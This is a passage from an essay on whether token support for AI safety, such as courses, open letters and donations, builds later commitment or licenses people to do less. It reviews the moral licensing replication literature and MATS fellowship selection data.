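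The remaining explanation is an inner wish for consistency, which many psychologists trace to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A registered report led by Vaidis (2024) failed to reproduce one of the main experiments behind that theory. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers (2024) replies to critics that this doesn't disprove the theory, since the study tested only one way of producing dissonance. Still, anyone who doubts licensing because its founding experiments don't replicate should be just as wary of the dissonance explanation.

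### When a first step should lead to a second

Good deeds seem to have opposite effects in different experiments, so psychologists have looked for the conditions that determine which effect occurs. Mullen and Monin's review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), groups the proposals into five themes, two of which concern how people think about what they did. Someone who thinks abstractly about a course ("I want AI to go well") should carry on, while someone who thinks concretely ("I did all six units") should feel entitled to a rest. Reflecting on the values behind the act should also encourage people to carry on, for the same reason.

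Whether a small contribution leads to a larger one also depends on whether the person sees it as commitment or progress. Someone who finishes a course may take that as a sign of how much the goal matters to them, or as a sign that they have made progress and can ease off. A completion certificate probably encourages the second reading. Identification with the cause matters too. In Scientific American's *Two Sources of Moral Behavior*, a scientist calls how far an act "gets into" a person's identity a critical factor. People are also less likely to treat a good act as an excuse for a later lapse when the lapse would clearly betray an identity they value, but declining to volunteer seldom does.

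The evidence for these conditions is weaker than the list makes it look. Many of the studies had no neutral group, so they can't distinguish licensing from people making up for a bad deed. Mullen and Monin also found almost no study in which one condition raised later good behaviour above the neutral level and the other lowered it below that level. So a condition may weaken licensing without producing escalation.

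Cost is the condition that matters most for token acts. In *Paying to Be Nice*, Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) argue that people come to see themselves as helpful, and act accordingly, only if a good deed cost them something. A free good deed reveals little about them, so it is less likely to lead to another and may even produce licensing. A laboratory experiment and a large field experiment both supported this argument.

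If they are right, signing an open letter does nothing for later commitment, or slightly harms it, while 30 hours of reading and discussion builds it. That fits Burger and Caldwell's finding, since a dollar offsets some of the effort of signing, and Freedman and Fraser's finding that women who answered the questions were more obliging than those who only said they would. It doesn't fit the petition about keeping California beautiful, which took a few seconds to sign and was followed by one of the largest effects in the field. Perhaps even a few seconds with a stranger on the doorstep takes effort that clicking a button at home doesn't.

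Neither experiment by Gneezy and colleagues seems to have been directly replicated, but Ferguson and colleagues tested cost indirectly by comparing studies in which people did a good deed with studies in which they only imagined one. They tested two other proposals in a similar way.

| Condition that should favour consistency | What Ferguson and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| A real first act instead of an imagined one (a stand-in for cost) | A gap of 0.32 in the expected direction, falling to 0.13 after adjustment and no longer significant |
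| Both acts serving the same kind of cause | A gap of 0.23 in the expected direction, falling to 0.03 after adjustment |
| Attention to values, identity or commitment instead of the deed itself | A gap of 0.10 in the expected direction, not significant |

Foot-in-the-door studies nearly always involve real acts, so they tend to look good on the first row for other reasons, and the adjustment allows for this. That row is a crude test of how much an act demands, because it counts signing a petition as a real act but not imagining a year of volunteering. The last row is also crude because it combines abstract thinking, commitment to a goal and demanding action, so if only one of them works, the result could understate its effect. Nobody appears to have retested the five themes separately with large samples.

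The same exercise can produce opposite results in different studies. Ferguson and colleagues note that a 2009 study by Aquino and others had people write about their own moral traits, much as the students in Sachdeva's study did, and found that they became more helpful. At least one later attempt to replicate licensing has also found consistency instead.

### Skills, contacts and information

A course can lead to further work without changing anyone's motives. An engineer who already wants to work on AI safety may not know how to run an experiment on a language model, who is hiring, or what a research proposal looks like. A few weeks of study can teach some of this. Discussion groups introduce people who may later start a project together, and a good hackathon report gives an employer a sample of work to judge.

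Charity experiments leave all this out, because anyone with a bank account can give $50. The first gift can affect the second by changing how much the donor wants to give, but it hardly changes whether they can. Starting a career also takes ability and an opening, and many people who want to do safety work lack one or the other. The number who enter the field is roughly

*entrants* = *N* × *w* × *s* × *j*

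where *N* is the number of people, *w* the share willing to make the move, *s* the share of those who have the skills, and *j* the share of those who find a job. Suppose that out of a thousand engineers 300 are willing, a fifth of the 300 have the skills, and half of those find a job. That makes 30 entrants. Now suppose that all thousand take a course which licenses some of them to relax, so that only 270 remain willing, but which raises the share with the skills from 20% to 30%. About 40 of them enter the field. The course has made people less motivated and still produced ten more safety researchers.

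If a course leaves the field with a tenth fewer willing people, an 11% improvement in the other two shares together makes up for it. That isn't hard to achieve with beginners, who have a lot to learn, but it might be with someone who has a doctorate in machine learning and friends at several safety organisations. A course can do little for that person's skills or contacts, so its effect on their motivation matters more.

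Practical benefits also last longer than moods. Someone who has learned to evaluate a model can still do it when a job comes up months later. This favours courses and hackathons over signatures and small donations, which don't teach participants anything or introduce them to anyone. A signature can, however, give organisers an email address, which lets them make the second request that every foot-in-the-door experiment depends on.

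Better information will also put some people off. A participant may discover that they dislike research, or that a hundred people apply for each post. If they would otherwise have entered the field, that counts as substitution, even without moral licensing. The field may not lose much if they would have been unhappy and left within a year. Skills are a bigger worry, because people can also use them outside safety work. Someone who learns to train and test language models on a safety course becomes more employable at a safety organisation, but also on the capabilities team of an AI company, which may well pay more.

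## The view that small contributions only show who was already committed

Perhaps the $200 gift had no effect on the engineer. Most people who give to an AI safety fund already care about AI safety, so the engineer might have given the friend the same answer without donating. On this view, token acts only show how much people already care.

The experiments on good deeds partly fit this view. If good deeds changed nothing, their average effect would be about zero, which is what Ferguson and colleagues found outside the foot-in-the-door studies. However, the average could also be near zero because licensing in some people cancels out consistency in others. The foot-in-the-door results are harder to explain by selection, because chance decided who got the small request, so selection probably isn't the only cause. But training programmes don't pick their participants at random, and selection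 alone can produce a large gap in their records.

### A course that changes nobody

Suppose 1,000 people hear about an AI safety course, and 100 of them are strongly motivated to work on the problem. Of these 100, 80% take the course, as do 20% of the rest. Later, half of the strongly motivated people and 2% of the rest enter the field, whether or not they took the course.

| | Strongly motivated | Everyone else | Total |
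|---|---|---|---|
| Take the course | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Take the course and enter the field | 40 | about 4 | about 44 |
| Skip the course | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Skip the course and enter the field | 10 | about 14 | about 24 |

About 17% of the people who took the course entered the field, compared with 3% of those who skipped it. The same 68 people would have entered if the organisers had cancelled the course, even though it appears to multiply people's chances by five. The gap exists because 31% of the course-takers were strongly motivated, compared with 3% of the others.

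The same arithmetic can make a growing course appear to be getting worse. If better advertising raises the share of less motivated people who enrol from 20% to 40%, the course has 440 participants and only 11% of them enter the field. The organisers might blame their teaching, but it had no effect before the expansion either.

A course that changes nobody could still be useful to recruiters. A recruiter who picks from the 1,000 at random finds a strongly motivated person one time in ten, and one who picks from the course finds one almost a third of the time. If *a* is the share of motivated people who do some act and *b* the share of everyone else who does it, then

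odds that a participant is motivated = odds for the whole group × (*a* / *b*)

For the course, *a*/*b* is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds of strong motivation rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. Easy acts are weak signals because people who don't care much do them too. If 90% of the motivated people and 60% of the others sign a petition, for example, the ratio is only 1.5, and about 14% of the signers are strongly motivated.

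Harder acts, by contrast, can screen out committed people who lack the time. Someone with a full-time job and small children may care a great deal about AI safety but not have 30 hours to spare. In the example, 24 of the 68 people who enter the field never took the course, so a recruiter who considered only course-takers would miss more than a third of them.

### What the MATS applications show

MATS, a research fellowship, pairs people with experienced AI safety researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026), an unsigned website dated 10 May 2026, analyses about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed the analysis publicly, but its *Summer 2026* page gives the same cohort size, 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and describes a similar multi-stage admissions process. The level of detail also suggests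 that whoever wrote the analysis had access to MATS's records.

According to the website's figures, 2,203 people applied and 804 reached the last stage, where mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made 126 offers. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines which of the applicants' earlier answers predicted whether a mentor would rank them. Applicants had ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes, and said how long they had been involved. They had also put a list of AI risks in order and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference order.

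The analysis measures each prediction by its AUC (area under the ROC curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom nobody ranked, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The same probability helps to interpret effect sizes, so an AUC of 0.646 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5, and one of 0.525 to less than 0.1.

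| Information about the applicant | AUC, all applicants | AUC, last stage only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of AI safety activity | 0.525 | 0.518 |
| Years of involvement | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Match with the reference order of AI risks | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Score for research, technical and soft skills | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The skills score comes from the website's review of the selection process. Like the rest of the last column, it covers only applicants for experimental research. Its 0.82 is inflated because MATS used the score to decide who reached the last stage.

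The number of activities predicted barely better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval for the AUC from 0.501 to 0.547. In the example of the 1,000 people, taking the course would have an AUC of about 0.70 for entering the field. The test on AI risks did noticeably better than the activity count. Mentors ranked 3.8% of the applicants who scored in the lowest fifth on the test and 15.1% of those who scored in the highest fifth.

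This doesn't refute the selection view. Everyone in the data had applied to a demanding fellowship, which already excluded most people with no interest in AI safety. A signal that separates interested from uninterested people in the general population may be useless among applicants who are all fairly interested. Mentors also wanted good researchers, so they would have passed over a deeply committed applicant who couldn't do the work. According to the analysis, the count also can't distinguish substantial from superficial involvement.

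The risk test also has weaknesses. A high score may come from careful thought about AI or from a course that taught the conventional answer. Someone with good reasons to disagree with the reference order would score low.

One successful applicant for the following cohort had no machine learning or AI safety experience on their CV. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), they say they had written papers on mathematics and automated planning, and got the impression that they were interviewed mainly because of an essay about a research idea. The introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with one of MATS's directors, also describes some tangible research output as a requirement in practice. The applicant spent 35 to 40 hours applying, longer than BlueDot's 30-hour course, so completing the application may be at least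 as good a sign of motivation as a course certificate.

Mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-time applicants. The first attempt may have spurred people to improve, or taught them how to fill in the form. But people who came close the first time may be more likely to reapply, in which case the returning group was stronger from the start. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* raises these possibilities but has no data to distinguish them.

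Being ranked is also different from doing good work later. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications from three earlier cohorts with mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme. All the measured application features together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. These figures are rough because each is based on only 55 to 67 fellows. A coding test predicted fairly well who got into MATS, but the website reports almost no correlation between test scores and mentors' later ratings. The summer 2026 cohort had no ratings yet, so the activity count could predict performance better than it predicted admission, or not at all.

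### How the signal wears off

A course certificate is evidence of motivation only while people who don't care about AI safety have little reason to get one. Suppose the course stays the same, but fellowships and employers start to favour applicants with certificates, and the share of less motivated people who take it rises from 20% to 60%. The ratio *a*/*b* falls from 4 to 1.3, and only 13% of course-takers are strongly motivated. If the share reaches 80%, the same as among the motivated, recruiters can learn nothing about motivation from the certificate.

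MATS gives applicants a reason to collect such evidence. *How to get into MATS*, on the programme's website, asks for clear "mission alignment" and recommends joining research programmes, attending technical boot camps and publishing blog posts. The advice is sensible, and anyone who follows it will probably learn a lot, but a person who mainly wants a well-paid machine learning job can follow it just as easily.

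Competition for places at MATS has grown a great deal. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, wrote in a discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 126 people, 5.7% of applicants, though the 2025 and 2026 counts may not be comparable. According to an updated version of Kidd's post, applications have grown by a factor of 1.8 a year.

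A low acceptance rate can reinforce itself, because it makes a place more prestigious and pushes applicants to add more to their CVs. But it doesn't show why people are applying. A thousand engineers who have just become worried about AI would lower the rate as much as a thousand who want an impressive line on their CV. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023) reports that MATS had expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker once it began to advertise more widely, but that the new advertising had not yet brought in large numbers of people.

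### Whether newer applicants are chasing prestige

Kidd argues that AI safety should grow much faster. He says he doesn't really understand the worry that growth will dilute the field's quality, because grantmakers and selective programmes such as MATS can keep their standards high even if outreach attracts many weaker people.

The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under the username habryka, arguing that people whom the field turns away feel that it owes them something and work to get past its filters instead of leaving. In habryka's view, this makes every way of judging talent less reliable, and in the worst case, organised groups try to make the field's judgement worse so that they can get in.

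habryka's *Paranoia* (2025), published the same week, explains the problem with a standard model from economics, the market for lemons. A lemon is a used car with hidden defects. Buyers who can't tell lemons from good cars offer less for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average car gets worse. An inspection would solve this, unless the people selling lemons also run the inspection business. In AI safety, the inspections would be things like certificates, references and blog posts, and applicants can learn how to produce them.

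Kidd replied that he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants. He said MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years, and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently improved. But habryka thought it was "very very obvious" that the typical participant had got worse. He claimed that by the end of a recent programme, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future).

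Kidd disagreed and thought habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical to experimental research. Fellows now spend more time running experiments and less time reading about strategy, which Kidd considers an improvement. habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors wanted only machine learning skill, and pointed out that one would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were gaming the process.

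Both could be right, since fellows may have become better engineers and less concerned about AI risk. The available evidence doesn't settle it. On the unsigned website, average mentor ratings stay between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts before summer 2026, with no clear rise or fall. The ratings may also not be sensitive to change. Mentors rate skill and mission alignment separately, but the two scores move together so closely that they may mostly reflect one overall impression. Ratings from the same mentors over several years would be more useful, because changes in who was mentoring couldn't affect them.

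In the comments on Kidd's post, one person who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had gone down slightly, although the fourth had included more very incompetent people. They said that some members of the eighth seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it.

Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't involve prestige. The first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and most of those people have now applied. Later, larger cohorts would contain more newcomers even if everyone in them were sincere. In the example, this would be like rerunning the course after most of the 100 strongly motivated people had taken it. This explanation seems at least as plausible as prestige-seeking, and more hopeful, since newcomers may become more committed with time.

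### Misleading others and misleading oneself

Moral credentials mislead the person who holds them. By contrast, an applicant who takes a course to impress employers may know that they don't care about AI safety and mislead only the employer. Recruiters can protect themselves by asking for samples of work, but that won't change the mind of a sincere person who thinks they have done enough.

Companies can also send misleading signals. "Safetywashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means making a company or product look more committed to safety than it is. An AI company can sign a voluntary pledge, publish a safety policy or fund a small safety team for a tiny fraction of what it spends building more powerful models. Outsiders learn little from these steps, because a company would probably take all of them whether it took the risks seriously or only wanted to reassure customers and regulators.

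## Whether moral licensing holds up in replications

The case for substitution rests largely on moral licensing, and the original experiments on it had small samples and wide margins of error. Since 2014, psychologists have repeated several of those experiments with far more participants, and others have run meta-analyses that try to correct for unpublished studies. Most of this work has weakened the evidence for licensing, although one recent analysis suggests that the effect may be real when people are being watched.

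### Flattering words and donations

*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* tested the claim that students who describe themselves in flattering words then give less to charity. The Dutch psychologists who ran the study used the original questionnaire. In the first attempt, 105 students wrote stories about themselves and then said how much they would pledge to a good cause. In the second, 150 students did a task about factory filters. In the third, 940 Americans did both tasks online and said how much of a $10 bonus they would give away if they won it.

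Using flattering words didn't make people less generous or less cooperative in any of the three studies. In the online study, people who had used unflattering words gave more than both other groups, perhaps to make up for what they had just written. This didn't happen in the student samples. When the team combined their results with the two original experiments, the average licensing effect was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35. That rules out an effect close to the original 0.62 but not a small one.

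The first two attempts were weaker tests than they look. The team aimed for a 95% chance of detecting the original effect, but their target of 63 people for the first attempt was only appropriate for detecting a difference among all three groups, including the students who called themselves greedy. With about 35 people per group, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.62 between the flattering and neutral groups was closer to 73%. The online study had more than 300 people per group and about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26, but less than a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.1.

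The replications may also have failed because of the writing task. In each attempt, between 44% and 56% of participants ignored the instructions by writing about someone else or denying that they had the traits. Those who did write flatteringly about themselves were no less generous than the neutral group, but this comparison is no longer randomized, and people who follow instructions may differ from people who don't. The team concluded that the task is unlikely to produce licensing. If so, the failed replications are weak evidence about petitions and courses, where people have actually done something.

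Replications using other tasks have also failed to find moral licensing. Urban and colleagues repeated the green-shopping research that Scott Alexander wrote about. Their studies had 1,274 participants and found no licensing, according to Kuper and Bott (2019) in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* Rotella and Barclay repeated a study in which people who recalled a recent good deed gave less to charity than people who recalled a bad one. According to Ferguson and colleagues, people in the new study who recalled a good deed gave more than those who recalled a bad deed or something neutral.

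### The average of 91 studies

A few failed replications are weak evidence against moral licensing if dozens of other experiments have found it. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect size of 0.31. They began the project partly because they and their colleagues had found licensing hard to reproduce. Published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones, and no other feature they examined clearly changed the effect size.

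The average study in this collection had 81 participants, or about 40 in each group. For an 80% chance of getting a significant result, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must be from zero to count as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for four in five studies to pass that threshold. With *d* = 0.31, the formula gives 163 people per group (165 with a small correction). If the true effect is 0.31, a study with 40 people per group has about a 28% chance of detecting it, and one with 15 per group, like Sachdeva's, has about a 13% chance.

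| True effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 41 |
| 0.31 | 163 |
| 0.18 | 485 |
| 0.15 | 700 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |

Experiments with this little statistical power should usually fail to detect licensing, yet most published ones reported it. Either the researchers were very lucky, or many failed studies are missing from the published literature, in which case the estimated effect size of 0.31 is too high.

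Kuper and Bott tried to estimate how much too high the average effect was. They started from a newer collection by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, which had reported an average of 0.32. They found that it listed an effect of about 0.5 from the green-shopping research as 3.2 and again as 3.5, because the original paper had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. After they fixed such mistakes and removed overlapping results, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27. They then corrected for missing studies in two ways.

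The first method, PET-PEESE, compares small studies with large ones. If journals published everything, both would report the same effect on average, with more scatter among the small ones. If journals prefer significant results, the smallest studies overstate the effect most, so reported effects tend to grow as standard errors increase. Researchers fit a line to this relationship and extend it to a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study. The effect at that point is the corrected estimate. If it clearly differs from zero, they redo the calculation with squared standard errors, which is more accurate when there is a real effect. For moral licensing, the corrected estimate was −0.05, which is slightly in the direction of consistency but not distinguishable from zero.

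The second method, a three-parameter selection model, jointly estimates the average true effect, how much the true effects vary between studies, and how likely a nonsignificant result is to appear compared with a significant one. If 30 of 100 studies are significant and only one in seven of the other 70 appears, readers see 30 successes and 10 failures. A sudden drop in the number of results just short of significance suggests that some are missing, and the model lowers the average to allow for them. This method gave an estimate of 0.18, still clearly above zero.

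The slope that PET-PEESE relies on can have causes other than publication bias, for example if researchers use larger samples where they expect smaller effects. The selection model works well when publication bias follows the pattern it assumes but may do worse when it doesn't. Kuper and Bott think the PET-PEESE estimate may be too low and the selection model's estimate too high. They mention one case in which PET-PEESE turned out to be right. Almost 200 studies of the theory that using willpower depletes it found an average effect of 0.62, but PET-PEESE put the effect near zero, and two large replication projects then found no effect.

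Ferguson and colleagues raise another problem that neither correction deals with. Both older collections included only experiments whose authors had predicted licensing. They left out experiments with the same design whose authors expected one good deed to lead to another, so the collections were slanted towards licensing even before journals chose which studies to publish.

### Hiring decisions, twenty years on

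Large replications are a better way to find out whether the effect is 0.18 or zero. The largest was part of Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same procedures. It repeated Monin and Miller's work on prejudice with 3,134 people and found licensing with an effect size of 0.15, compared with the 0.87 that Ferguson and colleagues give for the original study.

This result is probably the best single piece of evidence that moral credentials exist, since the sample was huge and the result wasn't selected from many failed attempts. But the effect is about a sixth of the original size, and it concerns an opinion about who would suit an imaginary job.

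A later replication of another of Monin and Miller's studies was less successful. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a registered report, repeated the star applicant experiment with 932 American adults recruited online, compared with 132 students in the original.

The effect on the later question about race was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants Xiao and colleagues included. The effect on the question about sex was in the opposite direction, between −0.38 and −0.50, so people with credentials leaned less towards a man than people without them did. Chambers (2024), who edited the review, called the outcome a "resounding non-replication" in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

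One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, suggested that the first choice may have changed its meaning. Students in 2001 may have felt they were choosing a black or female applicant despite the applicant's race or sex, whereas people now may feel they are choosing the applicant because of it. In the new study, unlike in the original, more people picked the star applicant when the star was black or a woman than when he was a white man. Bahník's suggestion could explain why the old procedure no longer works. If he is right, credentials depend heavily on how people interpret the first act, and nobody has tested how they interpret a course on AI safety.

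### A random sample of the literature

People who replicate studies tend to choose famous ones, which may not represent the rest, so Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew studies at random in *Moral Licensing*. They started with 224 articles and kept experiments that tried to produce licensing and could run online, which left about 110 studies from 53 papers. Twenty-two doctoral students in an open science course each repeated one study, and a second student checked the materials and analysis. They registered their plans in advance and used two and a half times the original number of participants.

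Donnelly and colleagues left one study out of the totals because its materials had changed meaning over time. They counted some of the others twice because the predicted results differed between two conditions, which brought the total to 25 findings.

| Outcome | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

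Two findings (8%) showed moral licensing, and one of those was only marginally significant. Five showed consistency, so in this sample a good deed was more likely to lead to another good deed than to a lapse.

The original studies were also too small. Even if the effects they reported were accurate, the typical study had only a 59% chance of detecting its effect. About six in ten studies should therefore have found significant results, but more than three-quarters did. If the replications give the true effects, the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting one. So many significant results would then be hard to explain unless many failures went unreported or researchers tried several analyses and kept the best.

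This doesn't show that there is no effect. Sixteen of the 25 replications (64%) pointed in the same direction as the originals. If direction were random, at least 16 would match about one time in nine. A replication with two and a half times the original sample can also still be small. If the original had 80 participants, the replication would have 200, which gives it less than a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. Donnelly and colleagues accept that licensing may exist and be smaller than people thought. They advise psychologists to establish one reliable demonstration before extending the idea to anything else.

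The seven significant results follow a pattern. Both licensing findings involved bad behaviour. In one, people were dishonest about their income, and in the other they were more willing to do something immoral. All five consistency findings involved giving to charity or protecting the environment. This is too few results to prove anything, but the same division appears in a much larger set.

### Doing harm and doing less good

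Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results from good-deed experiments, with 31,242 participants in all. After the good deed, some experimenters gave participants a chance to do something bad, such as cheating, and others gave them a chance to do something good, such as donating.

| What people could do afterwards | Number of results | Average licensing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Something bad | 67 | 0.25 |
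| Something good, outside foot-in-the-door studies | 109 | 0.03 |
| Something good, in foot-in-the-door studies | 37 | −0.43 |

Substitution in AI safety belongs in the lower two rows, because it means doing less good rather than doing harm. The field may lose out when someone signs an open letter on AI risk and then ignores a call for volunteers, but not when they sign and then cheat on their expenses. For lapses like ignoring the call, the average licensing effect is about zero, or strongly reversed in foot-in-the-door studies, where a small first act makes people much more likely to help later.

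Licensing theory would predict the opposite, since moral credentials should excuse an ambiguous lapse, such as not helping, more easily than a blatant one. Ferguson and colleagues tested this by picking out 87 results in which the later behaviour was a good deed of the same kind as the first. The average effect was −0.16, which indicates consistency rather than licensing. Foot-in-the-door studies probably account for some of that, but under a different definition of an ambiguous lapse, the average was still −0.06 and not significant. The conditions that should favour moral credits gave an average of about zero under both definitions.

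Xiao and colleagues also found no sign of the credentials theory's prediction that credentials work better within one area of life than across two. If neither theory can predict when licensing occurs, recruiters can't use the difference between credits and credentials to predict what graduates of a course will do.

Ferguson and colleagues speculate that the gap between bad and good behaviour may exist because people mostly look for an excuse when something tempts them. Cheating can bring a gain, whereas not donating only keeps what a person already has.

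Even the result for bad behaviour may not hold up. Kuper and Bott's two correction methods reduce the effect from 0.25 to −0.04 and 0.004. Ferguson and colleagues advise against treating the corrected figures as the true effect, and would assume only that the true effect is smaller than 0.25. If there is an effect, it is more relevant to engineers who give to safety organisations while working on AI capabilities than to people who take a course and do nothing else. It would apply to those engineers only if they saw their work as harmful, and many don't.

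The results also vary across experiments. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that the true effects outside foot-in-the-door research have a standard deviation of 0.27, so some set-ups could produce a fair amount of licensing and others as much consistency. They also excluded experiments where the second act took place in a later session, because participants might do other good or bad deeds in between. Their averages therefore describe what people do within an hour or so of a good deed, not career decisions they make months later.

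### Whether being watched makes the difference

Xiao's replication and all of Donnelly's took place online, where participants usually sit alone and answer anonymously. This could explain the failures if people do good deeds partly to impress others. Someone who has just been generous in front of an experimenter has made a good impression and can be a little less generous next time without ruining it. Anonymous participants make no such impression, so they don't have this reason to be less generous afterwards.

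In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this idea using 155 results from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders rated how closely participants were observed, but they couldn't tell for 35 studies.

| Who could see the participants | Results | People | Average licensing effect | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
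| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Other people were present but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Someone saw their responses | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Correcting for publication bias matters a great deal here, because across the whole collection the 88 published results had an average effect size of 0.26 and the 67 unpublished ones 0.02. Rotella and colleagues made the correction by averaging 36 statistical models, which differ in whether they assume a real effect and in what kind of publication bias they assume, if any. The method also produces a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. For observed participants, the data were about nine times as probable if licensing is real. For unobserved participants, they were more probable if it isn't, by a factor of about nine in the paper's summary table but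 less than three in its text.

If this is right, the replication failures don't refute licensing, and psychologists who moved their experiments online removed the effect they were trying to measure. Experiments run in person did show more licensing than online ones (0.30 against 0.09). The same data support the complaint about the story-writing task, since writing tasks like Sachdeva's averaged an effect of 0.01 and real good deeds averaged 0.26. However, these figures don't allow for publication bias, and the difference between types of task wasn't statistically significant.

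The figure of 0.51 is based on only eleven results from 546 people, which is about 50 people per result, or 25 in each group. A study of that size reaches statistical significance only if it finds an effect of about 0.57 or more. An average of 0.65 is therefore roughly what readers would see if the true effect were much smaller and only studies with significant results had been published. The corrected estimate has a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.79. When Rotella and colleagues repeated the analysis under six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and under one set the evidence slightly favored no effect.

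Rotella and colleagues reply that eleven results are enough for a meta-analysis if they agree with one another, and that these do. However, small studies that all had to meet the same threshold would also agree. Many Labs 3 alone had almost six times as many participants as the eleven results combined, and its effect size was 0.15.

Nobody assigned participants to be observed or unobserved, either. The comparison is between experiments run by different people with different tasks, so something other than the observer may explain the gap. Observation still predicted larger effects after Rotella and colleagues controlled for whether a study was online and whether it was published. But they call the result correlational and say there are too few studies to test how observation interacts with other design features.

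Observation also fails to explain some of the results it should. The first two Dutch attempts to repeat Sachdeva's experiments used paper questionnaires in a laboratory, as the originals had. The only difference in setting that the Dutch team knew of was the country. The Dutch students were presumably observed about as much as the American students, yet they showed no licensing. The two licensing findings in Donnelly's audit came from online studies, where the theory predicts little or no licensing. One came from research by Greene and Low, who, according to Ferguson and colleagues, had originally found licensing only when the later misdeed was private.

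In Monin and Miller's third study, changing the experimenter halfway through made little difference to the licensing effect. Rotella and colleagues recommend keeping the same observer throughout, since people may have to build a new reputation with a new one. If so, the change should have shrunk the effect, but the study was too small to provide much evidence either way.

If observation does produce licensing, an AI safety course with weekly video discussions would be riskier than a petition that people sign alone at home, because a facilitator and several peers see each participant's effort. But the theory also requires someone, preferably the same person, to see the later choice. It would therefore apply when a course graduate tells the facilitator that they can't help with next month's event, but not when a graduate decides alone, half a year later, not to apply for a safety job, which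 matters far more to the field.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning both whether participants do a good deed and whether they are observed. If the licensing effect is 0.51 with an observer and zero without, four groups of about 120 people (480 in all) would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer people than took part in the eleven observed comparisons. If the true difference is 0.22, the lowest of the alternative estimates, the experiment would need about 2,600 people in all. Rotella and colleagues know of only one study that has varied reputation directly, and they consider it too small.

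## Whether public support for a cause reduces later help

Much of the token support for AI safety is public. People sign open letters under their own names, put badges on their profiles and post course certificates where colleagues will see them. Critics call this slacktivism, meaning token support for a cause combined with an unwillingness to make a real sacrifice for it. UNICEF criticized it in a 2013 campaign called "Likes don't save lives". *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues, 2022) quotes one of the advertisements, which read, "Like us on Facebook, and we will vaccinate zero children against polio." UNICEF then asked readers to spend four euros on vaccine.

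The complaint can mean two things. Likes may not lead to any further help, which wastes a charity's time but loses it no supporters. Or they may make people give less than they would have given without the option to click a button. Only the second is substitution, and testing it requires a comparison with people who had no chance to show token support.

### Wearing a poppy and pocketing one

The best-known experiments on slacktivism come from *The Nature of Slacktivism* by Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), which reports five studies. One took place around Remembrance Day, when many Canadians wear a poppy to honour soldiers killed in war. Some people received a poppy to wear in public, some took one privately in an envelope, and others weren't offered one. A different experimenter then asked for a donation. People who had taken the poppy privately gave more than those who wore it.

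Kristofferson and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people help both to look good to others and to act on their own values. Wearing a poppy satisfies the first motive, so the wearer has less need to impress anyone by donating. Someone with a poppy in an envelope hasn't impressed anyone, and is more likely to see accepting it as a sign of what they care about and to act consistently with those values.

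If this is right, the gap should close when people who show support publicly also have their own values in mind, and in another of the five studies it did. The political science site Good Authority describes value alignment in that study as a match between people's public actions and their private beliefs. It says that Kristofferson and colleagues advise charities to promote the values behind their causes. They also found that people who already felt highly connected to a cause did not follow the slacktivism pattern. This exception would probably cover many AI safety researchers, but not a member of the public who signs a letter after seeing it on social media.

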